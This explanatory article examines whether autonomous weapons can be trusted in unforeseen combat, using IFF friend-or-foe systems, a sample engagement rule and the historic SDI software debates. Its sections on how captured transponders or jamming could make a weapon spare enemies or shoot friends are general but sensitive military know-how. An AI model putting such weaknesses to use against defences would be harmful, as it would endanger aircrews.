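# Can autonomous weapons be trusted in unforeseen combat, and can false friend-or-foe signals turn their rules against them?

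## What is the worry about autonomous weapons and false identification signals?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armies and navies have used such weapons for decades, largely to stop missiles and aircraft that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for a crew to handle one by one. Critics object to them on legal and moral grounds, and also worry about how they identify targets. They argue that a computer responds only to situations its designers provided for, so an enemy who knows or guesses the designers' rules can send signals that make the weapon spare an attacker or fire on a friend.

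Governments are now deciding how far to rely on such weapons. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems. In September, 128 states agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons at UN talks in Geneva, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Later that month, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026).

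### Who picks the target

Many weapons steer themselves, but an autonomous weapon also picks its target. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can "select and engage targets" on its own after somebody has switched it on. Weapons that an operator supervises and can override also count. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US categorizes these weapons by the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets, not by their technical sophistication.

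In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by when the target is chosen. A person chooses a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is therefore semi-autonomous, even though it homes in without further help. An autonomous weapon finds a target itself after a person activates it. Diplomats still argue over the wording of a legal definition, but a draft from the UN expert group, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), adds "identify" to "select" and "engage" in the list of tasks that the machine carries out alone.

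Military writers sort human control into three degrees by a person's place in the "loop" from detecting a target to attacking it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. South Korea has placed gun towers that can fire unaided in the demilitarised zone on its northern border. When the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) described the towers, their operating orders still required a person to approve firing.

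With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, has an automatic mode like this, and so does Aegis, the combat system that defends US Navy ships. Work explains that these modes exist for raids too large for human operators to handle. Crews can quickly take back control, which he says matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace.

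When a human is out of the loop, nobody can approve the attack or stop it. The usual candidate for such a weapon is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over enemy territory until it detects a hostile radar, then dives on it. Nobody designates the particular radar beforehand. A more recent candidate is Russia's V2U attack drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites reports that the V2U can find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved. It is unclear whether it actually does so. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but some pages later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

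These degrees describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as they describe the weapon. If South Korean commanders dropped the consent requirement, the same towers would immediately be out of the loop. A fast attack can have a similar effect without any order. Phalanx is an automatic gun that has protected US ships from missiles since the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report, it fires without human involvement when a threat leaves too little time for a person to react. A sailor with the authority to halt it may not have time to do so.

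### A friendly reply, and a rule that depends on it

An air defence crew works with tracks, which are objects that a sensor system is following but has not necessarily identified. Radar measures an object's position, speed and heading, but these don't show whose side it is on. An aircraft flying at 300 metres a second covers 30 kilometres in 100 seconds, so the crew may not have time to wait until it can see the markings on the wings, but if it fires at everything it will kill its own pilots. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that helps the crew recognise friendly aircraft. A device called an interrogator sends a coded signal, and a transponder aboard the aircraft sends back a coded reply. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may have a broken transponder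 and an airliner carries no military codes.

Commanders tell their crews what to do with such evidence in rules of engagement, the orders that say when force may be used and on what evidence. An autonomous weapon needs something equivalent in its software. Take this invented rule:

*If a track is inbound, fast and gives no valid friendly reply, engage.*

Real systems weigh more evidence than this sample rule does, but the rule shows the basic problem. The weapon fires only if all three conditions hold. Radar can directly measure whether an aircraft is inbound and fast, but no radar can measure whether the people in it are on the same side. The software instead checks whether a valid reply has reached the receiver. An enemy can exploit the difference between a valid reply arriving and the aircraft being friendly.

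One way is to produce a friendly reply. Suppose an enemy has captured a working transponder or found another way to send a reply that the interrogator accepts. His bomber is inbound and fast, and the weapon interrogates it. A valid reply comes back, so the last condition fails and the weapon holds its fire. This is a false-friend error, in which the weapon treats an enemy as friendly.

The other way is to stop a friend's reply from arriving. A pilot returning to base is also inbound and fast, and only her transponder's reply keeps the weapon from firing. If the enemy floods the frequency with noise, her transponder still replies correctly, but the weapon's receiver cannot pick out the reply. All three conditions for firing then hold, and the weapon shoots down its own side's aircraft. This is a false-hostile error, and because the victim is a friend, it is also fratricide. The enemy can do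 this without knowing any secret code, given a strong enough transmitter in the right place and some idea of what the weapon does when it receives no reply.

In both stories, the radar, the radio and the software work as designed, so inspecting them beforehand would not have revealed the problem. If a human supervisor's screen showed only a fast inbound track with no valid reply, he would have had the same misleading evidence as the machine. He could improve on its decision only if he had something more to go on, such as a flight schedule, a voice on another radio channel, or a suspicion that so many friendly aircraft would not all stop replying at once.

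The problem is worse when many weapons run the same software, because they will all react to a trick in the same way, while two human crews may react differently. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 report raises the possibility that an adversary who discovers one exploitable flaw could cause mass fratricide, since the whole fleet shares the flaw.

### The argument in three claims

The critics' case can be set out like this:

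1. The machine follows rules fixed in advance.
2. War produces cases that the rules do not fit, and enemies look for such cases.
3. So a human must judge.

A version of this worry appears in the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report, which records the view that no software can describe every possible circumstance, so an autonomous weapon can behave predictably only where people tightly control the conditions. Each claim can be challenged in a different way.

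A machine that uses the sample rule plainly follows fixed rules. The autonomous weapons that the United States has built can fairly be described the same way. Work explains that they compare what their sensors detect with a library of approved targets, and do not attack if they find no match. This is less obviously true of software that learns from examples, because nobody writes its rules by hand. Critics also complain that such software may develop behaviour its own designers cannot foresee. That complaint is in tension with the one about fixed rules, since the enemy in the stories above succeeded because the weapon was easy to predict.

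Few people deny that war produces awkward cases. Even Work, who favours more autonomy in weapons, warns commanders that AI is brittle when circumstances are unexpected or the context changes. Such cases can arise without any attempt at deception, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft over Iraq in 2003. The dispute is over how often they occur, how easily an enemy can create them, and how many of them designers can foresee and deal with in advance.

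The claim that a human must judge follows from the other two only if a person would do better in the same cases, with the time and evidence available at that moment. Work gives a reason to doubt this. He reports that in an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan, mistaken identification of targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those mistakes. People therefore misidentify targets often enough to matter, but this does not show that machines would have done better, since people made most of the decisions in that war and would have made most of the mistakes at almost any level of skill. Defenders of autonomy also argue, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report, that anyone who insists on perfect predictability holds machines to a higher standard than soldiers and may end up rejecting the more reliable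 of the two.

Keeping a human in charge can also give the enemy another signal to attack. Most of today's drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator. According to CSIS, when jamming, terrain or distance cuts that link, the drone falls out of the sky or drifts off course. A drone that chooses its own targets doesn't have this weakness, but an enemy can still feed false signals to its sensors.

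### Two kinds of trust

A general who asks whether she can trust an autonomous weapon may be asking how reliable it is under known conditions or how it will behave under unknown ones. Trials can answer much of the first question. Suppose testers make 10,000 fast approaches in friendly aircraft towards a weapon running the sample rule, and the reply fails to get through on 10 of them. The weapon would have fired on a friend once in every thousand approaches. That rate is useful as long as wartime approaches resemble those in the trial. If an enemy jams the frequency so that no reply gets through, the weapon fires on every friendly aircraft that returns at speed. The rate from the trial then no longer applies, even though the software is unchanged and the trial was honest, because the enemy now influences which cases the weapon faces.

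Official policy tries to cover both unforeseen combat and false signals. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI must also resist spoofing, in which a receiver mistakes a false signal for a genuine one. An approved weapon must go back to senior officials if it is modified and the expected enemy countermeasures have changed substantially. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urges states to keep a requirement for tests in realistic and variable environments, and for identification functions that are adequately predictable and reliable.

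Such rules usefully widen the range of known conditions, but they cannot make it complete, because testers can include only the tricks that somebody has thought of. The directive partly allows for this by requiring officials to keep watching for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. This monitoring may catch an unforeseen trick, though perhaps only after an enemy has used it once.

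Armed forces can also earn trust in a weapon by keeping it in places where surprises are rare. Work describes CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy introduced in 1979. It was anchored in deep water, listened for hostile submarines and released a torpedo at any it detected. He rates the danger of a mistaken attack as extremely low, and most of his reasons concern the surroundings. No civilian objects operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and stayed away. The mine also ignored surface ships.

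By contrast, the Pentagon never fielded an air-launched weapon called LOCAAS, even though it passed its tests. Its developers meant it to fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers, and destroy anything that matched its target library. Pentagon leaders decided against it because they feared it would attack the wrong thing, and their fear grew with the size of the area and the length of the search. A data link to an operator could have eased that fear, Work writes, but it would have raised the price and given an enemy something new to attack.

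## Does a computer act only as its designers anticipated?

The claim that a machine only follows rules people have fixed in advance predates the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought this could include more than arithmetic, and suggested that the engine might compose elaborate pieces of music if someone could express the relations between musical notes in a form it could work on. A person would have had to work out that form, but nobody would have written the pieces beforehand.

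The British mathematician Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had hurriedly worked out what they would do and got it wrong. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise us wrongly assume that anyone who grasps a fact instantly grasps all its consequences. An air defence programmer may know each of her 30 rules by heart and still not know what the weapon will do when nine of them apply at once.

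The American mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, went further. He rejected the popular view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and his best evidence was a program from IBM that played checkers (draughts). Programs of this kind give each possible move a score, in the simplest case like this:

*score = a × (value of pieces gained or lost) + b × (mobility of the pieces) + ...*

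The programmer chose the factors, and the program adjusted their weights by reviewing past games to find the values that best fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it was clearly better than the programmer, and tricks that had beaten it earlier could stop working.

Wiener found this alarming as well as impressive. Machines act faster than people, so the damage may be complete before anyone understands what a machine is doing and knows to switch it off. He compared this to a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. Wiener thought that armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not practice in real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won the game but destroyed the country.

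A program can surprise its designers, as Wiener feared machines would, and still be open to the complaint that it only follows fixed rules. This is possible because "anticipate" has two senses.

### Foreseeing cases and choosing variables

In one sense, a designer anticipates a case by thinking of it beforehand and deciding what the program should do. A program can act on cases that nobody anticipated in this sense. Whoever wrote the software for a pocket calculator never considered 48,213 plus 7,904, but the calculator adds them correctly because the rule for addition covers both numbers. Likewise, the sample rule (*if a track is inbound, fast and gives no valid friendly reply, engage*) would apply to a bomber that an enemy built in secret after the programmer finished. The checkers programmer lost to his own program, so he could not have pictured all of its winning moves in advance. Critics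 are wrong if they mean that a computer can handle only the particular cases its designers pictured.

In the other sense, a designer anticipates something by giving the program a way to take it into account. The sample rule takes only three things into account, and it handles four fast, inbound aircraft like this:

| Aircraft | Valid reply received? | What the weapon does | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
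| Enemy bomber with no transponder | No | Fires | Yes |
| Returning pilot whose reply the enemy jams | No | Fires | No |
| Returning pilot whose reply gets through | Yes | Holds fire | Yes |
| Enemy bomber with a captured transponder | Yes | Holds fire | No |

The ordinary enemy bomber and the pilot with the jammed reply give the weapon the same readings, so it must treat them the same way. Rewriting the rule or using a faster computer can't fix this while the weapon uses the same three readings. If *w* is the real situation, *s(w)* the readings it produces, and *f* the program, then the weapon's action is *f(s(w))*. When two situations produce the same readings, so that *s(w₁) = s(w₂)*, the action is the same in both, whatever *f* is.

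Game-playing programs do not refute this version of the critics' claim. The checkers program found better weights than its programmer had, but it was weighing factors that he had listed, and Wiener himself called that set of factors rigid. It was also clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. Wiener attributed this to its using one strategy throughout the game, although the value of pieces matters less once the board is nearly empty and the main problem is to get into position. Later game programs worked out their own factors, but their programmers still gave them the whole board. Everything that matters in checkers is on the board, and a player cannot pass off his pieces as his opponent's, but a combatant in war can try to pass off his forces as the enemy's.

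The part of the critics' claim that holds up is narrower than their usual wording suggests. A weapon doesn't necessarily fail whenever an enemy invents something. If a designer has the receiver measure noise on the IFF frequency, the program can tell a jammed channel from a quiet one. She has to think of measuring noise, but she need not foresee which jammer the enemy will use or where he will put it.

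### The moon over Greenland

In October 1960 a new American early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected its own signals reflected off the rising moon. Nobody retaliated. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

In *The limits of correctness*, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) used the alarm to explain what it means to call a program correct. Before anyone can write a program, somebody has to decide what the relevant part of the world contains, which for a warning system might be missiles, aircraft and satellites. This model, like any other, leaves most things out. A specification then sets out what the program should do with the things in the model, and a programmer writes code to meet it. Engineers prove a program correct by comparing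 the code with the specification, without checking the model against the world. The software could therefore have met its specification and still raised the alarm, because nobody had put the moon in the model.

Smith, Severo Ornstein and Lucy Suchman had made a similar point in a 1984 assessment for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), a group critical of military uses of computing. They said the warning system sorted every event into its existing categories. It had no category for moons, so it classified the moonrise as something else. Designers leave such things out, they explained, because people use background knowledge without noticing, which makes it very hard to write down. For example, someone who gives a friend directions to her house does not mention fallen trees or flat tyres, because she relies on him to deal with them.

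A designer can reduce the risk by adding a category for readings that fit no other. The moon's echo takes about two and a half seconds to return, far longer than a missile's, so a check on the full delay could have put it in that category. The weapons Work describes already have a similar safeguard, holding their fire when nothing in their target library matches. Such checks catch unusual readings, but an enemy who wants to deceive a weapon will try to produce ordinary ones.

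Another false alarm that Ornstein and his colleagues describe comes closer to deception. An operator mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, and the warning system reacted to a simulated attack as if it were real. Nobody meant to fool the computer, but a good simulation has to resemble a real attack, so the software had little basis for telling them apart. A flock of geese and a failing chip that put numbers into a message about how many missiles were on the way caused other alarms. Ornstein and his colleagues credited human common sense with preventing disaster each time, and added that people had so far always had enough time to use it.

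### The argument over battle computers

In 1983, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned to build computers that would adapt even to enemy behaviour nobody had anticipated. *Strategic Computing* set out a five-year, $600 million programme to give the Army self-driving vehicles, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help manage battles. DARPA reasoned that battles were getting faster, which pushed commanders to rely on computers, but also less predictable, which made computers with "inflexible logic" less useful. According to War on the Rocks, the main obstacle to progress in AI at the time was computing power, and DARPA wanted machines thousands of times faster than the existing ones.

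Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought that faster computers would not solve the problem. DARPA was relying on expert systems, programs that apply rules which programmers collect from human specialists. These programs combine their rules more flexibly than ordinary software does, but a programmer still has to choose the concepts and write the rules that use them. The three critics compared the concepts to building blocks. Expert systems could handle complicated arrangements of familiar blocks, often better than older programs, but they were badly equipped for a new kind of block. A faster computer can try more arrangements, but its speed does not give it new concepts.

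DARPA's plan reported that commanders were worried about how autonomous systems would behave in the transition from peace to war, when rules of engagement may change quickly. A fast inbound track that gives no reply might well be an off-course airliner in peacetime but a bomber once war has begun. The sample rule has no variable for whether a war has started, and radar can't supply that information, so somebody would have to add the variable and keep it up to date.

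The argument soon moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985) contains the essays that the software engineer David Parnas submitted when he resigned from the panel advising on SDI's computers. Parnas did not oppose weapons work and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, but he argued that nobody could know enough about the enemy to write SDI's software. Fire-control software relies on assumptions about its targets' characteristics, which determine how it recognises a missile, how often it samples the sensors and what it filters out as noise. An enemy can change some of those characteristics on the day of battle, and Parnas expected this to cause subtle but fatal errors.

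Engineers often protect a system against failure with spare parts and backups. Parnas had seen software cope well with failed components only under favourable conditions, which included that people could predict the likely failures from experience and that the failures were independent of each other. If a weapon has two IFF channels and each independently loses one reply in a thousand, both will fail together about one time in a million, but a jammer that covers both channels makes them fail together every time.

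Parnas also wrote that military software becomes reliable through use, as crews run into errors and programmers correct them. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A nuclear missile attack would be over too quickly for such corrections, and nobody could rehearse one realistically. This part of his argument is weaker against most autonomous weapons. An air defence battery, for example, can track friendly aircraft in exercises for years, and its makers can correct the software between battles. But it will still have to face a new deception with the software it is running at the time.

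SDI's defenders replied that the critics claimed too much. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note from the files of John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, answers Parnas and CPSR by name. It argues that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs, but takes no position on the radars or the weapons. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from the same files five months later, concedes that systems had failed in the space programme but accuses the critics of wishful thinking.

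The defenders had a point about verification. The proofs that Parnas had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported a proof for about 8,700 lines, the core of an operating system called seL4. But longer proofs do not answer Parnas's further objection that even if a program is proved to meet its specification, the specification itself might be wrong or incomplete.

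Parnas discussed decoys, which work on the same principle as false IFF signals, though he did not discuss IFF itself. A decoy gives a sensor the readings of a warhead, much as a captured transponder gives an interrogator the reply of a friend. Decoys are also a problem for the critics' conclusion that a human must judge. Parnas doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. If he was right, there was no expert whose rules a programmer could copy or who could be put in the loop. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman similarly conceded that in some of the situations DARPA had in mind, there might be no reliable way for either computers or humans to decide.

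Neither side won the argument outright. The United States never built SDI, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked. Opinions still conflicted in 1990, when Reginald Adams, an Air Force captain, covered them in his master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jon Jacky looks back on articles he wrote against both programmes in the 1980s and dismisses the replies from DARPA's defenders as bluster and evasion. *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, is more favourable, and says it would be misleading to call the Strategic Computing programme a failure. But that judgement applies to a research programme with many aims, which could produce good research without producing a weapon that adapts to an enemy's surprises.

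### Thirty yes-or-no conditions

Suppose a weapon's software checks 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the track is inbound, fast, or in an airline corridor, and whether a valid reply has arrived. There are 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, possible combinations of answers. At one test a second, day and night, testers would need about 34 years to try them all.

Designers cannot test a few combinations of inputs and assume that the rest will turn out much the same. Parnas explained why by comparing software with older kinds of engineering. An engineer who knows how a beam bends under 10 tonnes and under 12 can work out how it will bend under 11, because a small change in load causes a small change in the beam. In software, a small change in input can cause a large change in the result. If a program counts anything over 250 metres a second as fast, its decision can change from holding fire to shooting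 when an aircraft speeds up by one metre a second. A programming mistake may affect just one combination in a billion.

One way testers can avoid trying every combination is to divide the program into parts. Suppose the 30 conditions fall into three groups of ten, and each group feeds a single yes or no into the final decision. Each group then has 1,024 combinations, and the final step has eight. The resulting 3,080 tests would take 51 minutes. Parnas favoured building software from small parts for this sort of reason, but he warned that even well-organised programs produce surprises when the parts interact. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman give an example from electrical engineering. In 1965 a protective relay in Ontario operated as its designers intended and set off a chain of events that cut the power to about 80,000 square miles of the north-eastern United States.

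Another method is to test every pair of conditions in all four combinations of yes and no, on the assumption that most mistakes involve only one or two conditions. Eight tests are enough for all 30 conditions. In one test, every answer is no. In the other seven, each condition gets a yes exactly four times, and no two conditions get their yeses in the same four tests. There are 35 ways to pick four tests out of seven, which is enough for 30 conditions. Any two sets of four out of seven overlap, so any two conditions are both yes at least once. Because the sets differ, each condition is also yes at least once while the other is no. The all-no test covers the case where both are no.

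A careful tester would want more than eight tests. Even the sample rule applies only when three particular answers occur together, and tests that cover every pair of answers may never produce that combination. She would add tests for triples and for the cases that worried her most. But these tests, like random trials, can cover only combinations of conditions already on the list.

If nobody has listed "an enemy is jamming the frequency" as a condition, the testers could spend 34 years running the full set of tests and still miss the problem. At some point they would enter a fast, inbound track that gives no valid reply. The weapon would fire, as the specification requires, and they would record a pass, even though the same input could come from an enemy bomber or from a returning pilot whose reply the jammer had drowned out.

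If somebody thinks of jamming, the list grows to 31 conditions. Trying every combination would now take 68 years, but eight tests would still cover all the pairs, as they can for up to 35 conditions. The software also needs a rule for the new condition. If the weapon holds its fire whenever it detects jamming, an enemy can switch on a jammer and send bombers in behind it, so the programmer needs another rule. Parnas distrusted programs that grow like this, with a new rule for each case the old ones missed, because their behaviour is usually poorly understood and hard to predict in the end.

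## How does a weapon tell friend from foe?

The sample rule treats a friendly reply as a single yes or no. IFF equipment takes several steps to produce that answer, and any of them can fail even without enemy interference.

### A question and an answer

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres away. The radar measures the distance by timing the echoes of its pulses, and the bearing from the direction of its antenna. After a few echoes, the ship's software has a track that includes the aircraft's speed and heading but not its identity.

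The ship's interrogator then sends a coded query towards the aircraft on 1,030 megahertz. If a transponder on board receives the query, it checks that the query is genuine, then works out the answer and transmits it on 1,090 megahertz. An aircraft reflects radar whether or not its pilot wants it to, but it answers a query only if it carries a working transponder that is switched on and holds the right key, a secret number that friendly forces share.

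The ship's interrogator checks whether the reply is correct. Several aircraft may be in the same direction, so the software compares the reply's bearing and timing with the radar tracks to work out which aircraft sent it. If a valid reply fits a track, the software labels that track a friend. Otherwise the track stays unknown.

A radio signal travels 60 kilometres and back in 0.4 milliseconds, and an aircraft flying at 300 metres a second moves 12 centimetres in that time. A weapon can therefore repeat its friend-or-foe query many times before it has to decide. Whether repeating the query helps depends on why the first one got no answer.

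Interrogators can send several kinds of query, called modes. *Modes of Operation*, a US Navy training text, lists five for Mark XII, the IFF system that the United States and its NATO allies adopted in the late twentieth century. Modes S and 5 came later.

| Mode | What the reply contains | Users | Encrypted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type of aircraft or mission | Military | No |
| 2 | A number for the particular aircraft | Military | No |
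| 3/A | A four-digit code | Military and civil | No |
| C | Altitude | Military and civil | No |
| S | The aircraft's own address and other flight data | Military and civil | No |
| 4 | Evidence that the aircraft holds the key | Military | Yes |
| 5 | The same evidence and, optionally, a position | Military | Yes |

Air traffic controllers rely on modes 3/A, C and S, which need no secret equipment. An airliner or anyone else with a suitable transponder can answer in these modes, so a weapon needs a reply in Mode 4 or Mode 5 to have good evidence that an aircraft is friendly.

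### What the keys protect

*Who Goes There: Friend or Foe?* (1993), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes two dangers in identifying aircraft by question and answer. An enemy who can give the right answer could pass for a friend and fly through the defences. The enemy could also send the right question and make friendly aircraft answer, revealing their location and which side they are on. Encrypting both the question and the answer protects against these dangers, as long as the enemy does not have the keys.

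In an invented cipher far too simple for real use, the transponder multiplies the number in the query by the key and sends back the last two digits. If the key is 17 and the query is 34, the product is 578, so the right answer is 78. The ship also has the key, so it does the same calculation and compares the results. An enemy who records the answer can't count on reusing it, because the next query might be 51, for which the right answer is 67.

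An enemy who knew how this cipher worked could find the key by overhearing two exchanges. The first would narrow it down to 17 or 67, and the second would rule one of them out. A real cipher has to make it impractical to work out the key this way. Even then, an enemy might record a genuine query and send it again later to make friendly aircraft answer. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the encrypted form of the query must change frequently.

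Somebody then has to get new keys to every unit and guard them on the way. Some US Army air defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so onerous that it stifled their IFF training. The Office of Technology Assessment thought part of the problem might be the soldiers' perception and lack of motivation, since the keys were classified only "confidential", the lowest US level of secrecy. It also described electronic systems, then under development, that would send partial keys by radio. A local computer would turn these into the real keys and load them straight into the equipment, so nobody would need to know them or write them down.

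Allies need keys too, or their weapons will not recognise each other's aircraft. Sharing keys worried the Office of Technology Assessment because a temporary ally might later become an enemy. The United States could make the old keys useless by issuing new ones, but it could not take back what the ally had learned from the equipment. It still supplies such equipment abroad. In May 2026 it approved an emergency sale of air defence command systems to Kuwait, whose request included 24 IFF devices, as Binnie reported in *Iran conflict 2026* (2026).

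### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

Mode 4 dates from the 1950s. Its code changes only once a day, according to Aviation Today (2019). The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Pentagon office that handles arms sales to allies, says in its memo *Information on Identification, Friend or Foe (IFF) Systems* (2018) that Mode 5 adds a modern cipher, a signal that can carry more data, and authentication that depends on the time, which makes a recorded signal harder to reuse. Mode 5 also spreads its signal across a range of frequencies, which makes it less vulnerable to interference, according to HigherGov's *ID Systems*, a summary of US Navy budget documents.

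Two other additions are meant to help replies from friendly aircraft get through. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), describes a random delay before each reply. Without it, aircraft flying close together might answer at the same moment, and their replies would overlap. The second addition is a last query just before a weapon fires, called a lethal interrogation, which a Mode 5 transponder answers even if its crew has left it in standby.

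These features work only if the weapon uses them properly. In June 2013, US and allied forces tested Mode 5 off the US East Coast, flying 272 of 294 planned sorties. Fighters, helicopters and patrol aircraft with equipment from different makers could generally identify one another. But the Aegis system could not take part at first because the Navy's published startup instructions for its interrogator were wrong. Both Aegis and Patriot needed to improve at lethal interrogation. Some command systems identified aircraft but could not send the results directly to other units over Link 16, the radio network that allied forces use to share tracks. The Navy corrected the Aegis manuals and the services planned software fixes, so these results are a poor guide to how well the equipment works today. But they show that a friendly aircraft can fail to be labeled friendly even when its transponder is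 working.

NATO, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US National Security Agency required Mode 5 to replace Mode 4 by 30 June 2020, Aviation Today reported. RTX, which makes IFF equipment, says the US office responsible for Mode 4 keys stopped generating them that month. The deadline affected allies too. Britain spent £260 million fitting Mode 5 to more than 400 aircraft, ships, vehicles and radars, according to *New system reduces the risk of friendly fire* from DE&S, its defence procurement agency. Without Mode 5, British forces could not have joined coalition operations overseas.

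In 2025 and 2026, armed forces were still extending Mode 5, the established standard, to more units and replacing ageing equipment. The US Navy's budget line for aircraft identification equipment fell from $49.4 million in 2018 to a request for $3.0 million in 2026. According to HigherGov, part of that request was for updating a transponder that had been in service for more than 16 years, and the NSA also required newer encryption. Army Recognition reported that NATO's procurement agency ordered Mode 5 interrogators from the Turkish company ASELSAN in January 2026 for shoulder-fired missile teams, which may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. In April, Sagetech Avionics (2026) announced a ten-year contract worth up to $248.5 million for transponders, mainly for US Army helicopters, to replace equipment it described as obsolete.

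The F-16 fighter is getting a new unit that combines an interrogator and a transponder. US certification has two levels, one for the unit itself and one for the unit installed in an aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed the first level by October 2026, but the Air Force still had to test the unit in the aircraft, according to *BAE Systems’ New IFF System Moves Toward F-16 Integration* (D'Urso, 2026). A transponder that works on a bench may still fail to answer once installed, for example if the wing blocks its antenna during a turn.

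### Why silence does not mean enemy

Despite its name, identification friend or foe cannot identify a foe. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency defines it as a way to tell whether a platform is "friendly or unknown". An enemy bomber gives no valid reply, but many other aircraft don't either, and the reasons differ in whether a second query would help:

| Why no valid reply arrives | Would asking again help? |
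|---|---|
| The aircraft is an enemy without the key | No |
| It is an airliner or another neutral aircraft | Only in a civil mode |
| It is a friend whose reply was lost in noise or overlapped another | Probably |
| It is a friend with its transponder in standby | Yes, with lethal interrogation |
| It is a friend with a dead transponder or the wrong key | No |
| The interrogator is faulty or set up wrongly | Not until someone fixes it |

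A friendly crew may also limit its radio signals on purpose, because an enemy can use them to find the aircraft. A Raytheon employee told Army Recognition (2023) that limiting these signals is a primary means of avoiding detection. Doing so also makes it harder for allied aircraft to identify one another. Encryption reduces this tradeoff because a Mode 5 transponder does not answer a query that fails its check, but the transponder still has to transmit when an ally queries it.

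The Office of Technology Assessment noted that question-and-answer systems like IFF become useful only once virtually all the friendly forces in an area have them. If only half of a force's aircraft carry the right transponders, the other half will be silent, and a crew can conclude little from silence. The changeover to Mode 5 needed a common deadline because an aircraft that could answer only in Mode 4 would look unknown to an ally that asked only in Mode 5.

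### Identifying an aircraft without its help

To identify an enemy, a weapon needs evidence that does not depend on a reply. Non-cooperative identification uses an object's shape, emissions or behaviour. For example, the Harpy drone recognises a hostile radar by its signals, and some weapons compare their sensor readings with a target library.

The Office of Technology Assessment explained that an observer on the ground may begin with a warm blob in a thermal sight. He has to work out whether it is a rock or a vehicle, whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks, and whether a tracked vehicle is a tank. Even if he gets all this right, he may not know whose tank it is. Telling whose vehicle it is is easier for analysts who study photographs of an enemy country, because they can assume that the vehicles parked there belong to the enemy.

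During the Cold War, a weapon's type usually revealed its side, because NATO and the Warsaw Pact used different weapons. This no longer worked reliably in the Gulf War of 1991. Syria and France both fought on the American side, but Syria had the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French aircraft as France. A sensor could correctly identify the type of such an aircraft and still not determine its side. To do that, it would need to detect subtler differences, such as a different engine or radar frequency.

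These differences make up an object's signature, and a weapon can use a signature only if someone has collected it. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that identifying aircraft by radar would require data on dozens of types, each with several possible loads, from every angle. For example, if there were 50 types with four loads each, engineers would need 72,000 radar returns to cover every degree around the aircraft, and more to cover views from above and below.

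Collecting the data can be awkward as well as laborious. Allies may not want to share the signatures of their own weapons, and they may object if they catch the United States gathering them secretly. The data also need as much protection as encryption keys, because an enemy who sees them could learn which features the weapon uses to identify targets. Engineers would then have to choose other features and distribute the new data during the fighting, because issuing a new key wouldn't help.

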